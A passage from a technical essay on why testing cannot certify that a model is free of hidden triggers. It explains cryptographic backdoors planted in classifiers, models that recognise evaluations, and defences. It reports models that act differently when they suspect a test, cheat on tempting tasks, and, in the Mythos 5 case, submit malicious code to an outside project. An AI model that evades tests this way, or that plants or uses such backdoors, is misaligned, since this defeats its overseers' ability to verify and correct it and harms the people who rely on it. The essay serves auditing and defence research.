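The proof starts with a single test prompt, where the two models' outputs have a total variation distance of at most ε because the models differ only on triggers. Over m prompts, the overlap between the two models' distributions of evidence, defined as one minus their total variation distance, is at least (1 − ε)^m. A tester who cannot tell which model produced the evidence will sometimes give an estimate nearer to the wrong model's risk, and that estimate will be off by at least half the gap between the two risks.

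Suppose that ε is one in a million, δ is 1%, the safe model's loss is 0 and the unsafe model's loss on triggers is 1. The true risk is then either 0 or 0.01. With 10,000 test prompts, the bound implies an expected error of at least 0.0025 on one of the models. A tester who ignored the evidence and always answered 0.005 would be wrong by 0.005 on either model, so the 10,000 tests can at best halve that error, and only if the bound is attainable.

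### Testers who choose their own prompts

An adaptive tester chooses each prompt after reading the earlier replies and can go outside the test distribution. This tester can test the self-driving car in snow. The triggers can stay hidden from such a tester only if they have no theme or pattern that anyone could guess.

Srivastava achieves this by scattering them at random. The unsafe model contains a secret function h that assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The function is a polynomial with m random coefficients, built so that its values at any m inputs are independent of each other. Earlier replies therefore give the tester no clue about where the triggers are, and each new prompt hits one with probability ε. The chance of a hit in m prompts is at most mε, and until there is a hit, both models give the same answers. The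 expected error in the worst case is at least

(εL / 4) · (1 − mε).

This bound has ε where the passive one has δ. With the example's numbers, it is 0.00000025, ten thousand times smaller than the passive bound. It is smaller because scattering the triggers randomly hides them from users as well as testers. Averaged over the possible choices of h, a prompt chosen independently of h is a trigger with probability ε, whether it comes from a customer or the auditor.

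Triggers can be common in use and still rare for an adaptive tester only if the prompts in use depend on the secret. Their source must therefore have what Srivastava calls privileged information. Without it, a tester could imitate real prompts and would hit triggers at the rate δ. At a δ of 1%, 300 such prompts would be enough for 95% confidence. In Srivastava's cryptographic example of a large gap, the environment in which the model runs holds a secret key and uses it to turn every prompt into a trigger.

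An auditor who can randomly sample real prompts is in a much better position. About 18,000 correctly graded replies to such prompts are enough to estimate the average loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however the triggers are arranged. Srivastava also proves a favourable result for white-box testers who use a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations to detect triggers. But that theorem also assumes the tester has samples from real use, and a black-box tester with those samples could average the losses instead.

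All these lower bounds describe the worst model someone could construct. Srivastava notes that they do not imply ordinary trained models behave this way. Natural triggers usually have a theme, such as a topic or a language, and a tester who notices one odd reply can test similar inputs.

### Models that recognise tests

Privileged information can be a secret key, but it can also be whether the model is being tested. If a model can tell a test from real use, it can behave differently in each, and "this is not a test" is then a trigger that is rare in every test and common everywhere else. Nobody has to plant this trigger, because a model trained on text about AI evaluations may recognise a test from an implausible scenario or an artificial computer system.

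The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it tested whether four of Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes 297 simulated scenarios in which the models worked as research agents, and none attempted sabotage unprompted. If the scenarios had been independent draws from real use, the rule of three would have put the rate of sabotage below about 1%. But when asked, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from records of real deployment. AISI therefore could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

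A later investigation at the institute shows how this complicates comparisons between models. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight recent models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of its runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none.

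Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the much lower attack rates to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test in their written reasoning far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They still recommended that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously, even when the model has noted that its surroundings are simulated. When a model recognises tests, a failure is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass.

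*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that varied the cue directly. Two Anthropic models received a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate of Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The gap between the two models was 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The method needs only black-box access, but peralice found such measurements expensive and so tested only this one line.

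The method works only for cues that the tester knows about. Removing all the telltale details may not solve the problem either, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test. AISI observed this when an agent worked out that it was in a test environment.

### When a few random queries are enough

Black-box testing can certify that two things are identical if the tester knows in advance that both belong to a suitable class. Polynomials are the standard example. The polynomials x² and x + 2 can be evaluated modulo a prime number q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The inputs and outputs are then the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, which form a finite field. Modulo 7, the two polynomials agree at x = 2, where both equal 4, and at x = 6, where both equal 1, but differ at the other five inputs.

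The two polynomials could not have agreed at a third input. Two polynomials agree only where their difference is zero, and a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can therefore agree on at most d of the q inputs. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which several researchers discovered independently in the late 1970s, extends this to polynomials in any number of variables. Two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/q of all points.

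This makes testing very efficient. Let q be 2^31 − 1, a prime of about 2.1 billion, and let d be 1,000. Two different polynomials then agree on at most one point in two million, so querying both at one random point reveals the difference with probability above 99.9999%. The chance that two random queries both miss it is less than one in four trillion. These bounds hold even if the supplier is dishonest, provided that the supplier has to fix the polynomial before the tester draws the points.

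The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that the degree is low. Any function on the numbers from 0 to q − 1 is a polynomial of degree at most q − 1, including one that matches the reference polynomial on every input but one. For that pair, d/q is (q − 1)/q, and the lemma guarantees only that they differ on at least one input in 2.1 billion. By the sample-size formula, the tester would need more than six billion random queries for 95% confidence, compared with the two that were more than enough before. In the notation used for language models, the low degree ensures that ε is either zero or at least 1 − d/q, so two different polynomials cannot differ only on rare inputs.

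Neural networks have no comparable minimum. A hidden unit can receive ten signals, each equal to 1 if a particular word appears in the prompt and 0 otherwise. It adds them up, subtracts 9, and, like a standard "ReLU" unit, outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore 1 if all ten words appear and 0 if any is missing. A network with this one extra unit can behave exactly like the original on every prompt missing at least one of the words, and as differently as its designer likes on the rest. Choosing rarer words makes ε smaller without enlarging the network, so limiting the number of weights does not set a minimum. Limiting how sharply a network's output can change would help only for prompts close to one the tester has tried.

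A useful promise would have to state that any two models from some architecture or training procedure are either identical or differ on at least a known share of prompts. No such result is known for large neural networks. Ordinary training produced widespread differences between Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, but those runs were one set of small models, and a supplier could still add a unit like the one above. Srivastava lists as an open question whether any training procedure or architecture can provably prevent a model from behaving differently in a hidden context.

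## A loan classifier with a backdoor locked by a digital signature

If a supplier hides a fault behind ten unusual words, a tester may think of the words or a customer may type them by accident. Cryptography can remove almost all of that risk. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a supplier could add a backdoor to any classifier so that anyone with a secret key can turn any input into a trigger, but no tester without the key can produce a trigger with a feasible amount of computation.

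"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on past applications that Snoogle has not seen, which makes it hard for Snoogle to lie about accuracy. But Snoogle could build in a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the decision when an application contains a secret pattern. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which minor details to alter so that the bank approves the loan.

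Here the reference model is the classifier that honest training would have produced, and the candidate is the one Snoogle delivers. The bank has only the candidate, but the result also holds for an auditor who can query both.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it. For example, a phone installs a software update only if the company's signature on it is valid. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, then uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a message, but cannot use that key to sign anything.

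Goldwasser and colleagues use a demanding definition of security for signature schemes. The forger knows the verification key and may ask the signer to sign any messages. The forger succeeds by producing one valid pair of message and signature that the signer did not supply, even if the message is meaningless or is an old message with a new signature. The scheme is secure if every polynomial-time forger has only a negligible chance of success. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, so the backdoor needs no stronger assumption than the undetectable watermark.

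### A signature that overrides the decision

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One replaces honest training and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The two possible decisions are +1 and −1, and γ is the largest change to the input that the definition allows.

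In their construction, the classifier reads every input as a message w, a single bit y and a string σ of the same length as a signature. If h is the honest classifier, then

h̃(w, y, σ) = the decision that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y);

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

In an ordinary application, the bits in σ's position are whatever the customer entered. They do not form a valid signature, so the classifier returns h's decision. The backdoor key is the signing key, which Snoogle keeps, and the classifier contains only the verification key. The following table shows the decisions for Bob, an applicant whom the honest classifier refuses, assuming that changes to minor details don't change its decision.

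| Bob's application | Valid signature? | Honest classifier | Snoogle's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Bob wrote it | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| With random bits in the signature's place | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| With a signature copied from Alice's application | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| With Snoogle's signature for Bob's application | Yes | Refuse | Approve |

If signatures are n bits long, the altered application differs from the original in at most n + 1 bits. One common type of signature has 512 bits, so at most 513 bits change. A scanned application of a million pixels, with 24 bits of colour each, has 24 million bits, and changing 513 of the least important ones would be invisible. A typed form of 1,000 characters has only about 8,000 bits, so the change could affect 6% of them. The bank example, in which customers alter a few low-order bits of the loan amount, is a simplification,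 because ten bits allow only 1,024 variants of an application and the bank could try them all.

### Why no feasible test finds a difference

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every polynomial-time tester A that can only send queries,

|Pr(A outputs 1 when querying h) − Pr(A outputs 1 when querying h̃)|

is negligible. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker requirement for testers who see only averages, such as accuracy on a dataset, and a stronger one for testers who can read the whole network.

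To prove that the signature backdoor is black-box undetectable, they show that a successful tester could be used to forge signatures. Suppose a feasible tester finds an input on which h and h̃ disagree with probability p. A forger who has only the verification key could then proceed as follows:

1. Build h̃ from h and the verification key, which does not require the signing key.
2. Run the tester and answer its queries.
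3. Check every query for a valid signature.

The two classifiers can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the forger obtains a valid signature with probability at least p. This signature is a forgery because nobody with the signing key produced it, so p must be negligible if the scheme is secure. Whenever the tester fails to find an input on which the classifiers disagree, it receives the same answers from both and makes the same guess. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore at most p.

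If each query has at most a 2^−128 chance of containing a valid signature, a bank that sent a billion queries per second for a century would have at most about one chance in 10^20 of finding one. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because any method that did noticeably better could be used to forge signatures.

The two classifiers therefore agree on every input that a feasible tester can find. But every applicant still has a nearby input that flips the decision, and Snoogle can compute it immediately. The signing key is an example of the privileged information in Srivastava's analysis because it can make triggers common in use even though testers almost never find one.

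As with the watermark, anything the bank can measure without the key is practically the same for both classifiers, including accuracy and refusal rates by age group. But Snoogle can use its key to change the classifier's decisions, while the watermark's key only lets its holder recognise watermarked text.

Comparing the two classifiers becomes useful again once customers use the backdoor, because the bank's records then contain valid signatures. An auditor with the reference classifier can run it on a random sample of these records and look for decisions that differ. The bank in the example has no reference classifier, so it might notice only that some approved customers fail to repay. If somebody breaks the signature scheme, both testers and fraudsters will be able to find the triggers without such records.

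### Could someone see the extra circuit?

The network now contains a circuit for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues concede a careful reader might notice. Reading the network would not provide an input that triggers the backdoor, because the forger in the proof has a complete description of h̃ and still cannot find one. But a reader who recognises the circuit could defeat the backdoor without such an input, either by removing the circuit or by using the verification key to reject every application that contains a valid signature.

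The closest evidence on how likely a reader is to recognise the backdoor comes from "architectural" backdoors, which add a branch to the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added part. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 participants compared clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. Before any warning, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one participant found the mechanism in one of the two models, and several marked harmless parts as suspicious.

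The second study was small, and its participants had no special tools for finding hidden logic. A signature check might also be easier to recognise than the branches in these experiments. But a supplier could disguise the circuit. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does this with obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its function. Other constructions hide a backdoor in weights that look normal.

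The theorem also assumes a malicious supplier. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a working signature check by chance, and the proof does not show how often suppliers plant one. Childress and colleagues report that a scanner from the security company Protect AI examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some of these issues were structures that resemble architectural backdoors, but at the time of the survey, no public analysis had shown that any of them could be triggered. The survey therefore cannot establish how common real backdoors are, and whether an auditor should worry about one depends mostly on the supplier's motives and opportunities.

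### What examples of the backdoor reveal

If one fixed secret pattern triggers a backdoor, anyone who sees the pattern in one application can copy it into others. A digital signature prevents this because it is valid for only one message, so copying it into a different application does not trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

The definition of non-replicability compares an informed attacker with an uninformed one. Both have the classifier, but only the informed attacker can request backdoored versions of any inputs it chooses. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that receive different decisions, and the informed attacker may not reuse a backdoored input from an earlier request. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every informed attacker, there is an uninformed attacker whose chance of success is at most negligibly lower.

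The definition compares attackers because a classifier may have such pairs regardless of the backdoor. For example, an applicant just below the loan threshold may get approved by reporting slightly more income. Finding that pair of applications doesn't require knowledge of the backdoor.

The proof again relies on unforgeability, since the informed attacker would have to forge a signature to produce a new input with a valid one. Any success must therefore come from an ordinary weakness of the classifier. The uninformed attacker can find the same weakness by generating a new pair of keys and putting the new verification key into the classifier. They can then sign as many examples as the informed attacker's method requires, and the method works just as well as it would with Snoogle's examples.

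A bank that seized 1,000 backdoored applications from Snoogle's customers could prove that the backdoor existed, but it could not use those applications to make a new one that worked. It could also run them through a replacement classifier, but they would reveal a second backdoor only if Snoogle had reused the same key.

### Certifying robustness to small changes

Neural networks often make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to mislead them. A robustness certificate is a guarantee that no change below a certain size can flip a decision. Suppose an ideal training method produces a classifier with no backdoor and no adversarial examples. Adding the signature backdoor then creates an adversarial example for every input.

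Any certification procedure that works by sending queries is a feasible tester. If it certifies the honest classifier 99% of the time, it must also certify the backdoored one 99% of the time, apart from a negligible difference. The backdoored classifier's certificate is then false for every applicant. The argument also applies to future query-based procedures, but not to procedures that read the network.

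The backdoored classifier is as safe as the honest one against attackers without the key, so an auditor could still truthfully issue a weaker certificate stating that no outsider can feasibly find a small change that flips a decision. This would protect the bank from ordinary fraudsters, but not from Snoogle or its customers.

Few real classifiers are free of adversarial examples, even without a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether an attacker without the key could find changes as effective as the key-holder's. If such an attacker can easily find them, the backdoor gives Snoogle little extra power, and the auditor already has a reason to reject the reference classifier.

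The bank can also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which adds random noise to an application several times and averages the classifier's outputs. For outputs between −1 and 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, they prove that the smoothed outputs for x and x′ differ by at most

(e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

whatever the supplier has done to the classifier. If the backdoor moves inputs by a distance of 1, a σ of 7.7 limits the change in output to 0.5. Smoothing requires only black-box access, but more noise can make the classifier less accurate. The bank must also know roughly how large the backdoor's changes are, and a supplier who knows σ can plan for larger ones.

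*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids that weakness by sending queries far from the original input. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so the most common result over many repetitions is almost certainly right.

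The method depends on the known structure of addition. The paper extends it to tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and to some other tasks. A credit score might be close to a linear formula, but nobody knows a comparable formula for a language model's replies.

A bank could instead examine each application for a trigger as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a defender who can read the network. The paper requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide it too easily. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that even with this restriction no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits.

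### Identical outputs, but no response to training

The bank might also briefly retrain the classifier on its own data to try to disrupt a backdoor. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A weight stays the same if changing it slightly has no effect on the loss.

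The weights in the signature circuit usually have no such effect. The bank cannot produce a valid signature, so the circuit rejects every training example, and in most natural designs it would still do so after a small change to its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the backdoor would typically survive the bank's retraining.

Some architectural backdoors can survive even complete retraining. Childress and colleagues report that Langford and colleagues reset all the weights of an image classifier and retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time because it was part of the network's structure, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

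Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result, which requires neither a backdoor nor cryptography. For every neural network N, there is a network N′ that is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper, such that

N′(x) = N(x) for every input x, and ∇ℓ(w) = 0 for every loss function ℓ.

Here w stands for the weights of N′, and ∇ℓ(w) is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. These derivatives are all zero, so gradient descent leaves N′ unchanged, no matter how many steps the user runs or what training data they use.

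The proof uses a majority vote. N′ contains three copies of N and outputs the answer that at least two of them give. Before any weight is changed, all three copies agree. Changing a single weight can affect at most one copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The final unit counts the votes and answers "yes" if they add up to at least 1.5. Since the total is always 0 or 3 while the copies agree, a slightly different threshold would give the same result. No small change to a single weight can therefore alter the output, so every derivative is zero. Changing two copies together could alter the output, but the gradient only measures the effects of changing one weight at a time.

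Unlike the network with the signature backdoor, N′ gives exactly the same output as N on every input, so even a black-box tester with unlimited time and computing power would find no difference. But the two networks respond differently to training whenever N has a nonzero gradient.

The proof requires each copy to give a definite yes-or-no answer. Units with hard thresholds like this have zero derivatives at almost all weight settings anyway, which is one reason developers usually train networks through smooth outputs. The theorem therefore shows what a supplier could build, but ordinary networks do not usually behave this way. Someone with the weights would also quickly notice that training had no effect and could then look for the three copies.

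This matters to the bank if the auditor approved the reference classifier on the understanding that the bank could correct it later. Suppose the classifier refuses too many self-employed applicants, and the bank plans to fix this by fine-tuning it on corrected decisions. N′ makes the same decisions as the reference, mistakes included, but this fine-tuning would have no effect on it. Two models can therefore behave identically on every input without being equivalent for someone who plans to fine-tune them.

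Less extreme differences, like the one between the two versions of the two-weight network, can arise without a malicious supplier. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that ReLU networks have equivalent versions whose loss rises arbitrarily steeply when the weights change. Some training methods exploit such differences. *ARO* (2026) describes "symmetry teleportation", in which the trainer replaces a network's weights with others that give the same loss but a better gradient, so that later training goes faster.

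A malicious supplier could also build a model that becomes harmful when fine-tuned. *Watch your steps* (2025) demonstrates language models that perform well on safety evaluations but develop hidden harmful behaviour when a user fine-tunes them on the user's own data. To check for this, an auditor has to fine-tune the reference and the candidate on the same data and compare the results, which requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service. Even then, the comparison covers only the datasets and training settings the auditor tries.

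## A network whose backdoor stays hidden when its weights are inspected

A bank that could read the weights of Snoogle's classifier might spot the circuit that checks signatures. The bank could only judge whether its network looked like one that honest training might have produced. It could not check the weights against a reference file, because training starts from random numbers and two honest runs on the same data produce different weights.

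Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no polynomial-time tester can tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, even when given the full architecture, weights and training data. They constructed such a backdoor for one simple type of network. The supplier trains the network honestly on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

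### Random Fourier features

The network uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 to make certain classifiers cheaper to train. It has one hidden layer, in which each unit computes a feature of the input x:

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here g is a list of random numbers from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, one for each number in x. The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x. The number b is random and lies between 0 and 1.

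Training leaves g and b unchanged. It only sets an output weight w for each of the m features, and the classifier's decision is the sign of

w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

Setting these weights is as easy as fitting a linear formula, but the cosines let the classifier distinguish groups that no straight line could separate.

### How the key flips every feature

Snoogle picks a secret key k, a list of mostly zeros with the same length as x. It then draws every g so that the inner product ⟨g, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5, whereas for an honest g it could be any number. The entries of g otherwise look like ordinary random numbers.

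To use the backdoor, a customer adds k to their application, which increases ⟨g, x⟩ by ⟨g, k⟩. A cosine keeps its value after any number of full turns and changes sign after an extra half turn. Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, so the feature is cos(2π·0.1), or about 0.81. If ⟨g, k⟩ is 0.5, the feature becomes cos(2π·0.6), or about −0.81. If ⟨g, k⟩ is 3.5, the result is the same, because the extra 3 adds three full turns.

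The following table shows a network with three features and an applicant whom it refuses.

| Feature | Output weight | ⟨g, x⟩ + b | φ(x) | ⟨g, k⟩ | φ(x + k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Weighted total | | | −0.17 | | 0.17 |

Every feature changes sign, so the total does too, and the refusal becomes an approval, whatever output weights training produced. Because the inner products are only close to half-integers, the new total is only approximately the negative of the old one, so the proof requires that no applicant's total be extremely close to zero.

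### Why the weights look normal

Each list g is a point in a space with as many dimensions as x has numbers. In Snoogle's network, these points lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has 100 nonzero entries, the construction gives it a length of 20, and the layers are about 1/20 apart. The points follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution in every direction at right angles to the key. Along the key, the layers are so close together and follow the bell curve so well that the mean and variance are almost exactly those of a Gaussian. Several backdoor detectors look for directions with unusual variance, and this test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

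If the bank knew the key, it could immediately check whether the inner products were near half-integers. Without the key, it would have to search for the right direction, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of nonzero entries. Telling such layers from a true Gaussian is a form of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists, and much of post-quantum cryptography depends on closely related problems being hard.

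The proof that the backdoor is undetectable shows that a feasible tester able to recognise Snoogle's networks would make CLWE easy. Given a batch of lists g of unknown origin, someone could build a first layer from them, train the output weights as usual and run the tester on the resulting network. The result would reveal whether the lists had hidden layers.

This argument holds for any training data and any efficient way of training the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. It also holds if Snoogle gives the bank the random numbers and the bank repeats the training, which would produce exactly the same network. So a proof that Snoogle ran the training program correctly would not rule out the backdoor unless it also showed that the random numbers came from a fair source.

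Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with two standard numerical libraries. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no evidence of a difference from clean networks. A few tests that fail to detect the backdoor add little to the proof, but the experiment shows that a supplier could build it without special cryptographic software.

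### Limits of the construction

In most modern networks, training changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They leave open whether either backdoor would survive further training, and Collins and colleagues did not test this. With a key of length 20, moving g by 0.0125 in the key's direction changes ⟨g, k⟩ by 0.25, enough to stop the key from reliably flipping that feature. Nobody has shown how far ordinary training would move the weights in that direction.

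Unlike the signature backdoor, this one has a key that is easy to steal. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, then add it to any other application. The bank could also use the key as evidence, because nearly all the inner products in Snoogle's network are within 0.01 of a half-integer, compared with about 2% in an honestly trained network.

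The key's value to an attacker is also doubtful. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that an attacker with the key can change the input far less than a natural adversarial example would require. But Bogdanov and colleagues report that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that an attacker can efficiently find even smaller changes without the key.

A rough calculation suggests that adding a random list of length 20 to an application typically shifts the angle in each cosine by many full turns, so the new features are unrelated to the old ones and the decision flips about half the time. An applicant who can try several random changes would soon find one that works. The theorem still proves that inspecting the weights can miss a planted difference, but this difference gives Snoogle little that an outsider couldn't get by trial and error.

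### Networks with more layers

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor for deep networks that does give its owner a provable advantage. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The owner can turn any input into a very different one that produces nearly the same output, which is the opposite of what Snoogle's backdoor does. This could cause a false match in a recognition system.

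If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance between the backdoored and honest networks, weights included, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, this is about 0.01, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than guess. In the random-features construction, by contrast, such a tester could find the key by trying every direction.

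The distance can be this small because an honest network almost certainly has similar pairs of inputs too. Nobody can feasibly find those pairs if standard lattice problems are hard, but the supplier chose the backdoored network's matrix together with a secret that generates them. The two networks are therefore nearly equivalent by any test, and the risk comes from the supplier's secret. A bank can remove that risk by drawing the random matrix itself.

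*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, but the networks it counts as clean are copies of the original with random noise added to the weights. An auditor who has the original weights could see immediately that the supplier had changed them.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* gives the most general extension so far, which works with any training method. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that no feasible tester can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function.

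A simplified argument shows how this can hide a backdoor. Suppose Snoogle adds a rule to the classifier that overrides the decision if a pseudorandom generator G turns part of the input into a certain 256-bit string r. If r is random, almost certainly no input produces it, because G has at most 2^128 outputs. The rule then never applies, so the scrambled classifier is indistinguishable from a scrambled honest one. Snoogle can instead pick a secret 128-bit seed and set r to G's output for that seed, so that any input containing the seed triggers the rule. No feasible tester can tell this r from a random one, so the scrambled classifier still looks like a scrambled honest one.

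Like the signature backdoor, the paper's full construction is non-replicable. Text has no last digits in which to hide a seed, so for language models the paper also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in the wording of a text.

These results need stronger assumptions than the signature backdoor does. They require that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, and that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before delivery. The paper justifies the assumption about suppliers by the wish to protect trade secrets and training data, but it describes its constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider current obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. An auditor could also refuse to approve any network that the supplier has obfuscated.

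### Backdoors that come only from training data

In all these constructions, the supplier controls the random numbers or the weights. An attacker who can only tamper with the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attacks that act through the labels of the training examples. If training can teach the network which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure on the same number of labelled examples. The attacker therefore cannot teach the network a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

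Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, but did no better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

The defender still needs a source of labelled examples of the trigger, and the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. But it suggests that cryptographic hiding is mainly a concern with suppliers who control more than the data. Auditors with access to the weights have found hidden objectives that ordinary training had put into language models.

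### Checking each input as it arrives

The bank may still be able to recognise applications that use a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues study this defence as a game that starts from a class of functions, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. A referee draws a random input from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
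3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. After a fair coin toss, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

Without the random trigger, the defender might have no way to detect the backdoor, because if two functions differ on a single input, either could be the clean one.

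Whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number d such that, for some set of d inputs, the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "approve if income is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can approve or refuse any single applicant, but it cannot approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer.

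Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender draws a random sample of inputs, records how the received function answers them, and uses a learning method to predict from these examples alone how a clean function would answer the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the received function's actual answer.

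Each sample must be much larger than d for the prediction to be reliable. It must also be much smaller than 1/ε, so that it probably contains none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed. A sample can meet both conditions only if d is much smaller than 1/ε.

In a rigid class, an attacker who changes very few answers has to use a function that looks strange, because its answer on the trigger does not fit its other answers, whereas in a very flexible class any answer fits. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, the defender provably wins with probability at least 98.5%. If ε rises to one in a thousand, the attacker can limit that probability to about 50%.

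Rare triggers therefore help this defender, although they make random testing harder. But the VC dimension of a large neural network is usually at least about as large as its number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, the guarantee applies only if the attacker changes far fewer than one answer in a billion.

The general strategy also takes exponential time, but it becomes feasible if a computer can learn the class efficiently from examples. Their result that no feasible defence works for all polynomial-size circuits assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation.

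Reading the function can be much faster than learning it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random bits. Leaves that each receive at most one input in 100,000 together receive at most 1% of all inputs, so a random input rarely lands in one. If ε is below one in ten billion, a trigger almost always lands in one of these rare leaves, because a backdoor in a leaf that received more inputs would usually change too many answers. The defender therefore only has to reject any input whose path depends on 17 or more different bits.

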